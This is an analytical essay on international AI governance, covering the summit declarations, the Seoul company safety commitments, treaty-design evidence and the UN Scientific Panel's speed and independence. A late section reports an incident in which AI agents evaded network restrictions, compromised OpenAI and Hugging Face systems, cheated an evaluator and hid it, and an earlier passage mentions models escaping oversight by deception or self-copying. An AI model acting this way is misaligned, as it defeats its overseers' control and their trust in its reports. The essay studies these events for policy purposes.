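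Supporters of a deal between the United States and China can point to the two countries' power, but it is harder to show that either has a motive to agree. Chesterman observes that in talks on autonomous weapons, the states most able to deploy them tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. If the same is true of frontier AI, the two governments whose agreement matters most will be the most reluctant to give it.

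Chesterman also argues that major changes to global institutions usually follow a crisis. The UN came out of the Second World War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments sometimes act quickly, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, but climate change shows that even broad scientific agreement may not be enough to make them act. By mid-2026, after Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected users, Chesterman saw signs that cybersecurity fears were making governments more willing to act on AI.

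That could support the case for preparing an agreement before leaders want one. Scher and colleagues hope that leaders will act once they understand the danger, and want a text ready by then. But a crisis could also make each government more determined to get ahead.

Chesterman adds that private companies make many of the most important decisions, including what to build and how fast. In the Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights. A treaty between the United States and China would likewise bind the two governments, which would then have to control the companies.

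They have strong tools for this, though governments do not use them consistently. The United States, for example, restricts chip exports and has cut off foreign users from Anthropic's models. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Chesterman also warns that much of the economy now depends on these companies' success, which gives any government a reason to hesitate.

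### Consent, chips, sites and talent

A pact between two powers would affect countries that had not agreed to it. A treaty does not legally bind states that have not joined it, but under the draft agreement, members would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members could also impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt an outsider's AI development by other means.

Joining would not give a state an equal say. A French developer planning a medium-sized training run would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, while the French government would have no such power over American or Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues compare the Executive Council to the IAEA board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members from every region of the world.

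Supporters could reply that superintelligence would endanger people in France whether or not their government had a vote, and that without a pact a few companies would decide for them. This gives outsiders a reason to want an agreement, but not to let two foreign governments control it. Once the system was working, for example, the council could add members and a limit could still be lowered in an emergency, since the technical body could act first.

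The two powers would also need practical help from others, starting with the Netherlands and Taiwan, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Involving Taiwan is especially awkward because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

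Other governments control sites where companies can train models. The new American restrictions on rented chips are evidence that data centres in third countries matter. The draft would require members to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Finding clusters that small would take local police, customs officers and electricity records in every country that might host one.

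Researchers can also move between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. This small number makes them easier to monitor, but it also means that a country outside the agreement could make substantial progress by recruiting a few hundred of them. Some already work outside the United States and China, including at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

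Countries with chips, sites or researchers could demand a say in return for their help, and Scher and colleagues expect that some of them may join the council. The Netherlands, unlike Kenya, would have a strong claim to a seat.

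## Does adding countries weaken what is agreed?

If the Netherlands deserves a seat because of its chipmaking machines, other countries can make similar claims, and a small group will not stay small for long. How much this matters depends on whether agreements get weaker as countries join. The AI summits offer a rough test, because the number of countries endorsing the main text rose from 28 in November 2023 to 90 in February 2026. Political scientists have tested the same idea on much larger samples, using environmental treaties and trade between GATT and WTO members.

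### What governments agreed at the four summits

The four summits produced five main texts, because leaders and ministers issued separate ones in Seoul.

| Text | Who endorsed it | United States | China | Severe risk | Specific duty or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Models could cause "catastrophic" harm | None, except to meet again in 2024 |
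| Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Not mentioned | None |
| Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Help with chemical or biological weapons; escape from human oversight | Aim to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
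| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | None |

The Bletchley summit produced the starkest warning. Governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) requires almost nothing of them. They resolved to cooperate and encouraged developers to be open about how they would control dangerous capabilities, but they promised no particular test, law or report. They also qualified their plans five times with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". New Zealand joined in October 2024 without having to do anything new.

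The more practical results of the Bletchley meeting were outside the declaration. The United States and Britain each announced an AI safety institute, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the think tank CSIS. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, discussed safety testing with leading developers, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul. They supported a network of AI safety institutes and called for cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity, but did not mention severe or catastrophic risk. The next day, however, the ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.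 The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts.

The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, the closest thing to a deadline for government action in any of the five texts. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The list also omits Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, but includes Mexico and New Zealand.

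In Paris, governments promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to GNA's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025). They also discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at a summit. They praised the earlier summits' safety work but adopted no risk thresholds. ThePrint's *Paris summit calls for human-centric approach* counted 58 signatory countries, and the Law Gazette later counted 60. About twice as many countries signed as at Bletchley, but without the United States the signatories had at most a quarter of the computing power.

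The New Delhi declaration has the longest list of endorsers. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) names 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. The declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" more than fifteen times. In the New Delhi passage on "secure and trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

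### What companies promised at Seoul

Companies, not governments, made the most specific promises of the summit series. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments had 16 signatories when the British and South Korean governments announced them in May 2024, according to AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, and Zhipu.ai from China, whose government signed nothing at the summit. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

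Each company promised to publish a safety framework, focused on severe risks, before the Paris summit. Each also promised to assess a frontier model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. The company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it had done enough to reduce that risk. It would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models were getting.

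Under the framework, the company could continue developing or deploying a model that reached a threshold only if it judged that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. The company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could do that. No government made a comparable promise at any of the four summits.

The commitments give companies wide discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed them. A company that set very high thresholds could keep its promise without ever having to stop. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. They can withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, although they should share more with their home governments.

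The commitments also required less of companies that already had a framework of this kind than of those that had none. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published one in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the summit, so much of their promise was to continue work they had already started.

These commitments are differentiated because each company sets its own thresholds. As in Gilligan's model, a reluctant member can join without lowering anyone else's standards. The ministers in Seoul had a harder aim, which the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes as shared thresholds. Shared thresholds would have been closer to one rule for everyone and would have given a reluctant government more power to weaken that rule.

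### Why the later texts contain less about safety

The two texts with the most endorsers contain nothing about severe risk, as we would expect if adding countries weakens what is agreed. But while the number of countries more than doubled in the nine months between Seoul and Paris, a new host also chose a new agenda, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as US president. Five texts are too few to separate these causes statistically, though some details in the texts help.

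In Seoul, the ministers' text, endorsed by 27 countries, was more specific about severe risk than the leaders' text, endorsed by ten. This may be partly because ministers deal with details that leaders leave out. The ministers' text was also more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, which had almost the same number of endorsers. However, China endorsed the Bletchley text but not the Seoul one. If the Chinese government was unwilling to accept work on thresholds, its absence made the stronger text possible. That would be a reason to consider which countries take part, since leaving out a dozen willing ones would not have strengthened the text.

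The last countries to endorse the New Delhi declaration did not weaken it. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, is almost word for word the text that governments adopted nine days later. It has the placeholders A, B and C where the endorsing countries should be. After the summit, India's technology minister announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The total later rose to 89, then 91, then 92, as countries such as Colombia and Guatemala endorsed the same text.

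The Paris text was also nearly final before the summit began. Three days before the opening, EU governments received the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which differed from the previous version only by a small change to the title.

The number of countries could still have weakened the text earlier. A host that hopes for 90 endorsements has a reason to leave out anything that one of those governments might refuse, even before talks begin. The February draft for New Delhi was already a revision, so negotiators may have removed stronger wording before then. In either case, the text would be weaker because the host wanted many endorsements, and a host satisfied with 30 could have asked for stronger commitments.

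The host's agenda is a good explanation for the change of subject. France wanted to talk about public interest and sustainability, and India about access and development. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, calls the Paris declaration a "welcome shift" from the earlier focus on AI safety. Anyone who thinks the first summits neglected other harms could reasonably prefer the later texts' priorities.

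But the agenda does not explain why the New Delhi declaration is so weak on India's own priorities. Governments "take note" of a charter on access to AI, principles for retraining workers and several other voluntary projects, and no government promised computing power, money or training places. Britain's declaration involved less than a third as many countries, and it contained no firm promises on Britain's main priority either. The declarations were weak from the beginning, and between Seoul and New Delhi they lost mostly a description of the danger and a plan to define it.

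The change of government in Washington probably had a large effect. The United States had endorsed all three earlier texts. Three weeks after Trump took office, his vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The US government did not explain its refusal to sign, but Vance's speech suggests that it feared even a mild statement would encourage regulation.

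Britain seems to have refused for the opposite reason. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. If the official explanation is true, a stronger passage on security might have won over Britain, but probably not the United States.

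Inviting fewer countries would not have prevented this dispute, because both countries had belonged to the smallest groups at Bletchley and Seoul. A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose "industry-led voluntary measures" suited it better. The shallow G20 accord of September 2026, based on an American text, is further evidence that American preferences mattered more than the number of countries involved.

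Commercial competition was also growing. DW reported that Vance warned other countries that buying cheap Chinese technology "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Emmanuel Macron, the host, also wanted to cut red tape, though he argued that AI needed regulation to be trustworthy. This competition makes governments wary of costly obligations, and a smaller group would not help because it would still have to include the fiercest competitors.

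The number of countries was therefore probably not the main reason for the change. American policy and the hosts' agendas explain more of it, and both would have been the same in a smaller meeting with the same host and the United States present. Governments never tried to negotiate real duties at the summits, so the summits provide no evidence of how such negotiations would have gone.

### Broad and narrow AI bodies

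The June 2026 comparison of 15 AI bodies and agreements provides a few more cases. Guey and colleagues scored each one from 0 to 5 by counting how many of five features it had: a budget, a secretariat, a published charter, a defined membership and rules for voting. They also scored breadth from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body.

Excluding China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which was only a proposal at the time, the nine bodies with a breadth of 0.5 or less average 3.1 for formal structure, and the five broader ones average 2.2. This difference is consistent with the trade-off, but the score measures formal structure, and a body can have a charter and a secretariat without requiring anything of its members. The OECD's AI principles score 4, although they are not binding. The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue together score 3, which is more than Bletchley or Seoul,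 and neither can tell a state what to do.

The averages also depend on a few unusual cases. The EU's AI Act has the maximum score of 5, but it is a law made by a union with its own parliament and courts. Without it, the narrower group's average falls to 2.9. Among the broader five, a Chinese declaration from 2023 scores 1, and the average without it rises to 2.5. Removing both cuts the gap from 0.9 points to 0.4.

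The breadth score depends on more than the number of countries. The African Union's AI strategy scores 0.33 because it is regional, although the union has 55 members, while the Bletchley Declaration, with 28 countries and the EU, scores 0.60. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other people might score some cases differently, and they had not yet tested how often two people would agree. They designed the comparison to show where China's organisation would fit, and it does that better than it measures depth.

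### What 211 environmental treaties show

Environmental treaties are a much larger sample, and many of them contain real obligations. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) studied 211 treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They checked each text for features such as numerical targets or a way to settle disputes, then compared these features with the number of countries that had ratified the treaty by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. Their statistical model allowed for the type of environmental problem and how long each treaty had been open.

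| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Help for any member that needs it | +79% | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Specific targets put countries off, as supporters of small groups would expect. Monitoring and enforcement had no clear effect. Help with money or technology attracted enough countries that it could more than offset the effect of targets. By the model's estimates, a treaty with targets and help for developing countries would attract about five times as many ratifications as a similar treaty with neither.

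The UN climate convention of 1992 set no numerical targets for cutting emissions, and 170 countries had ratified it. Only 109 had ratified the later Kyoto Protocol, which did set targets. But the Montreal Protocol had targets, monitoring and enforcement, and 164 countries had still ratified it. All three agreements offered help to developing countries, so this help did not guarantee that countries would accept demanding terms.

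The 648% figure is probably too high an estimate of the effect of aid alone. Negotiators are more likely to include aid for developing countries when they already want nearly every country to join, and such treaties would attract more members even without it. The study also recorded only whether a feature was present, so a treaty that called for a short report every few years could count as having monitoring, just like one with inspectors. Bernauer and colleagues accept that much of the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties may be nominal, which would explain why it didn't deter countries from joining.

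A more basic limitation is that the sample contains only treaties that governments concluded. If a hundred countries spent ten years arguing about strict targets and gave up, the study would not include their failure. It also would not show whether negotiators had weakened a treaty's targets to please reluctant governments. Bernauer and colleagues asked how the terms of a finished treaty affect the number of countries that join, not whether having more countries in the negotiations affects the terms.

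Environmental treaties seem to have worked best when they combined demanding rules with firm offers of help. None of the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi combined a demanding safety rule with a firm offer of help. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments paid most attention to safety and offered developing countries little more than general support. In New Delhi, they discussed skills and access to AI but left out safety.

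### What happened as the GATT and WTO grew

Following one institution over time shows more directly how new members affect it. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) follows the GATT and the WTO, measuring how much more two countries traded when both were members rather than what the agreements said. If that increase in trade shrank as membership grew, the institution had become shallower in practice, whatever its rules required. This is close to depth in the sense used here.

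They used a gravity model, the standard statistical method for studying trade between pairs of countries. Their main sample has 681,086 observations from 1948 to 2012, each recording one country's imports from another in one year. The model allows for lasting features of each pair, such as distance or a shared language, and for anything that affects all of a country's imports or exports in a given year, such as a recession. The estimated bonus from GATT membership, measured in logarithms, is

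bonus = 0.33 − 0.06 × ln(number of members)

The formula gives a bonus of about 0.19, or roughly 20% more trade, with the ten countries that were members for most of 1948. By about 60 members, in the mid-1960s, the bonus was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO began in 1995 with a larger bonus and 98 members, by the researchers' count. Its bonus declined faster and was no longer statistically significant by about 148 members, which the WTO had by 2005.

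Two countries that belonged to the same regional or bilateral trade agreement traded about 50% more with each other, while two members of the larger GATT or WTO traded 8% more.

The result is less secure for the GATT than for the WTO. In the main sample, the estimated decline of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.05, so it could easily be due to chance. The decline is clearer in the GATT years alone. Under a different estimation method, which includes pairs of countries with little or no trade, the GATT had no measurable benefit to lose at any size, but the WTO's benefit still faded as it grew. In a third analysis, using other researchers' data, the GATT more than doubled trade at first and then became less effective, though its effect on trade stayed positive.

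These checks do not separate the effect of GATT's size from the effect of its age, because membership grew in almost every year. The first members could make big, easy cuts to the very high tariffs left after the Second World War, which left less to cut in later rounds. Membership might have become less valuable for that reason even if nobody had joined. The model allows for changes in each country's circumstances but not for a gradual fall in what membership was worth to a pair of countries. Newer members may also have had less to gain from trading with one another than the founders did.

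Bearce and colleagues blame the practice of consensus, which let any member block a decision. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. They cite an earlier finding that only about two-fifths of rulings in favour of the complaining country led to full compliance. Members could also block new rules, so governments that had cut their tariffs could protect their industries in other ways, for instance by keeping their currencies cheap. Under the WTO, the losing country could no longer block a ruling, but any member could still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 the appeals court had only one judge left, when it needs three to hear a case.

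Consensus decision-making did not always prevent deeper agreement. The trade round that created the WTO was slow, but it produced new rules on services and intellectual property. The United States and the European Community used their economic power to force the deal through. An institution can therefore add members and deepen its agreements if its strongest members want it to, although the weaker ones may have little choice.

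A single government has less power to block a text at the AI summits or in the UN General Assembly than it had in the GATT, because neither needs everyone's agreement to adopt one. The GATT's experience is a stronger warning for the Global Dialogue in 2027, when the co-chairs have to find "common understandings" among governments. If they treat every objection as a veto, each additional government will make it harder to agree on a specific text. They could instead record which governments support each proposal, so that one objection would not remove it from the text.

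## Which route moves faster?

If governments treat every objection as a veto, negotiations take longer and the agreed text becomes less specific. Supporters of small groups expect the UN to be slow for this reason, and its first meeting on AI took more than four times as long to arrange as the first summit, at Bletchley. But later summits have also taken longer than Bletchley, and most of the UN's delay came before its Scientific Panel had any members.

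### Five months and 21 months

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced on 7 June 2023 that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. It opened 147 days later, and governments published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Britain could move quickly because it had few parties to consult. It named two representatives in August to lead the talks and published five objectives on 4 September. That left eight weeks to settle a text with the governments it had chosen to invite.

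UN members took 652 days, or about 21 months, to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first Global Dialogue.

| Date | Step on the UN route | Days since the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2024 | General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact | 0 |
| 17 January 2025 | First consultation with governments | 117 |
| 19 March 2025 | First full draft of the resolution | 178 |
| 26 August 2025 | Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 | 338 |
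| 25 September 2025 | Launch of the Dialogue; call for Panel candidates opens | 368 |
| 4 February 2026 | Secretary-General proposes 40 members | 500 |
| 12 February 2026 | Assembly appoints them | 508 |
| 3 March 2026 | Scientific Panel first meets | 527 |
| 1 July 2026 | Panel publishes its *Preliminary Report* | 647 |
| 6 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue opens in Geneva | 652 |

Almost four months passed before the first consultation. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) records another consultation with governments on 19 February and one with outside groups the day before. According to Morse (2025) of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the first full draft followed on 19 March. Governments then negotiated for 160 days, only 13 more than Britain took to prepare its whole summit.

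Negotiators revised the draft UN resolution on the Scientific Panel on AI at least four times. In the third revision, they specified that it covered only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. They had more difficulty agreeing on who would have influence over the scientists. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance on its administration and to have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel through which a government might influence the Panel. Both sides wanted to protect it from big technology companies.

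Governments never agreed on detailed rules for the Panel. Oweke writes that they adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency and left the Panel to devise its own procedures. Some of those months of argument therefore ended without a decision, and the Panel had to work out its procedures while writing its first report.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the open call for members, which closed on 31 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Staff from the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General announced the members 96 days after the call closed. A host government could have invited 40 experts within a week, but few of the 2,600 applicants would have had a chance of being chosen.

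The Assembly appointed the 40 members only eight days later. The United States forced a vote and opposed the appointments, even though two of the members were American, and lost 117 to 2. According to the United Nations, Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. But deciding by vote also kept the process moving. The members' terms began the same day, whereas a body that needed unanimity might have spent months looking for names that the United States would accept.

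The comparison with Bletchley depends on the starting date. Britain had already decided to hold a summit when it announced one, while the Compact's signatories had agreed to create two bodies without settling how either would work. The UN took 314 days, or about ten months, to get from the resolution that settled most of this to the first substantive session in Geneva. The total from the Compact would be a year if the September 2025 launch event counted as the first meeting, but Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* describes that event as informal.

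The UN can also act fast when it does not need its members to agree first. The Secretary-General set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit opened, and it published an interim report that December. The slow part of the UN route is getting 193 governments to agree on what a new body may do, but they do not have to repeat that negotiation every year.

### Later meetings and the pace of AI

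One government in a hurry organized a summit in five months, but Switzerland will take about 17. It offered in January 2026 to host one and will hold it in June 2027. The gap between summits has grown each time, while the UN's second Global Dialogue will open less than ten months after the first.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a way to compare these gaps with progress in AI. It measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted by how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. If the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows over *t* months by a factor of

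growth = 2^(t/d)

Progress was slower earlier in the period. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study that found a doubling every four to seven months, so the table includes a slow case of 7 months as well as METR's 3.6 months.

| Interval | Months | Growth in task length if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
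| British announcement to Bletchley | 4.8 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Bletchley to Seoul | 6.6 | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Seoul to Paris | 8.7 | 2.4 times | 5.3 times |
| Paris to New Delhi | 12.2 | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| New Delhi to Geneva summit (June 2027) | 16.0 | 4.9 times | 22 times |
| Global Digital Compact to first Global Dialogue | 21.4 | 8.3 times | 62 times |
| First Global Dialogue to second (May 2027) | 9.9 | 2.7 times | 6.7 times |

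Between the Compact and the Geneva meeting, the tasks that AI could complete probably became eight to 62 times longer. A diplomat who had learned in September 2024 what models could do would have been badly out of date by the time governments met to discuss them. Neither the summits nor the UN meets often enough to keep up. At the current rate, task length grows about tenfold between annual meetings, and a more efficient host or UN office could do little about that.

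Some agreements still apply even when AI advances quickly. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to assess each frontier model before release, and that promise also covers models nobody had planned at the time. A limit on computation or a list of dangerous capabilities would need regular revision, but so far governments have not authorized anyone on either route to revise one between meetings.

The summit route's lead is much smaller than the five months suggest if we measure the time until somebody has to change what they do. The Seoul companies made their commitments in May 2024, more than 11 months after Sunak's announcement, and had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. That deadline fell about 20 months after the announcement, almost as long as the UN needed to hold its first meeting. The summit route is still ahead by this measure, because the Global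 Dialogue has not produced any comparable promise.

### Two assessments with the same chair

Each route has also produced a scientific assessment of AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has led both, which makes them easier to compare than a summit and a UN conference. Governments at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the science of frontier AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. At the UN, the members of the Scientific Panel elected Bengio co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

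| | *International AI Safety Report* | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at Bletchley, 2023 | Global Digital Compact, 2024; resolution 79/325, 2025 |
| Who chooses the experts | Chair recruits the writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | Secretary-General proposes 40 people after an open call; General Assembly appoints them |
| Main outputs | Interim report, May 2024; full reports, January 2025 and February 2026; shorter updates, October and November 2025 | *Preliminary Report*, July 2026; first thematic brief, September 2026 |
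| Scope | General-purpose AI: capabilities, risks and safeguards | Non-military AI of all kinds: opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Support staff | Britain's AI Security Institute | UN staff |

Bengio's team published the interim report on 17 May 2024, 197 days after the Bletchley summit. The UN's Scientific Panel published its *Preliminary Report* 647 days after the Compact, so the UN took 450 days longer. Most of the gap arose because the UN didn't ask for candidates until 368 days after the Compact. Recruiting the experts and writing the report then took 279 days, 82 more than on the summit route.

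The writing itself was quick. Panel members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and they published four months after their first meeting. That timeline somewhat overstates the UN's speed, because Bengio's other team had by then published two full reports and two updates that the Panel could draw on, and the Panel cites one of the updates. A new group of scientists surveying the field from scratch, under a chair who had never done it before, would probably have needed longer.

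The Panel also had more topics to cover. Its report has seven areas, including agriculture, jobs, human rights, child safety and the progress of AI itself. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the co-chairs' different concerns at the presentation: Bengio's about deceptive AI behaviour and the risk of catastrophic harm, and Ressa's about whether the forces behind AI will deliver its benefits. But the Panel names general-purpose systems as its main topic, so the two assessments overlap a good deal. Bengio leads both, so agreement between them should not count as two independent judgments.

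Both assessments are far faster than their environmental counterparts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years to complete each cycle of reports, and the equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three. Governments help choose the questions those bodies study, and they review the drafts and approve the summaries, line by line in the IPCC's case. Neither AI assessment needs this approval. Leaving out policy recommendations also saves time, because governments have less reason to demand control over the text.

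Speed has drawbacks for both governments and scientists. Oweke points out that the long cycles, though frustrating, allow extensive review, and that findings can become irrelevant to policymakers if scientists work in complete isolation from governments. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a summary they approved line by line than AI reports they had no part in writing.

### The Hugging Face breach

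Once the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI existed, it could react to events. Between May and July 2026, AI agents, which plan and act with little human supervision, got around network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. According to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, nobody had directed the individual steps.

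The Panel published that brief on 21 September 2026, less than three months after the incident ended and as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. The summit route had no comparable occasion because its leaders were not due to meet between February 2026 and June 2027.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release on the brief, Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long worried about had now occurred together in a real system. These were a goal that conflicts with what people want, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but it was more concerned that current training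 methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not estimate how likely people are to lose control of more capable systems.

This was fast analysis rather than fast governance. The Panel described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous failures, for instance by reporting incidents, but it offered these practices as options that no government or developer has to adopt. Its analysis relied on disclosures by the two companies and an investigation by METR, so it could work only as quickly as they published. The Panel also released the brief unedited, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

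Two weeks later, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accused the Panel of turning a company's failures into a technical mystery. They argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving them a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing the rules weakly. They also objected to passages that described agents as though they had motives, such as a willingness to "sacrifice" a reward for the group.

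The Panel had anticipated part of this criticism. It explained in the brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour followed from corporate choices about training, testing and access. Tucker and colleagues thought the disclaimer did not excuse the language elsewhere.

The two accounts of the breach are compatible. OpenAI could have secured its tests better, and agents that search for loopholes would still be harder to contain than ordinary software. The disagreement matters more for what governments do next. Tucker and colleagues want them to rely on corporate liability, which already exists and does not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe. The Panel also discussed liability, but saw difficulties in proving what caused a harm, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one company to pay. A court could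 make a negligent company pay for a breach like this one, but compensation would be of little use after a disaster as large as the ones Bengio worries about.

### The Panel's independence and its donors

Because governments cannot edit the Panel's reports, it has to earn trust in some other way, and critics doubt that it has done enough. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, published a week after the *Preliminary Report* itself, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that readers could not tell how the Panel protected itself from governments or industry. The Panel had thanked its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But it had not published how much they gave, any conditions attached, or its members' declarations of interest.

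The General Assembly decided to rely on donations, so three rich countries and a private fund helped pay for a report that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and a few companies. Tucker and colleagues said they had no evidence of capture, but argued that itemised disclosure would let others check.

By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government, although each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. That would have kept employees of AI companies out of the final decisions,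 but the main committee would have known less about frontier models.

The dispute over money grew sharper in September 2026. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A conflict of interest makes the Panel's independence harder to accept on trust, particularly when the Panel has just published a brief about one of those companies, but it does not prove that anybody changed a finding.

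The critics also question the Panel's evidence. The Panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies on developers' benchmark scores and related research for its claims about what AI can do. Tucker and colleagues single out the estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. METR, which produces such estimates, does not build frontier models, but it depends on developers for access to some of them. The critics can fairly ask the Panel to explain how it weighs such evidence, but their objection is a weaker reason to reject the estimate, since few people outside the companies have better data.

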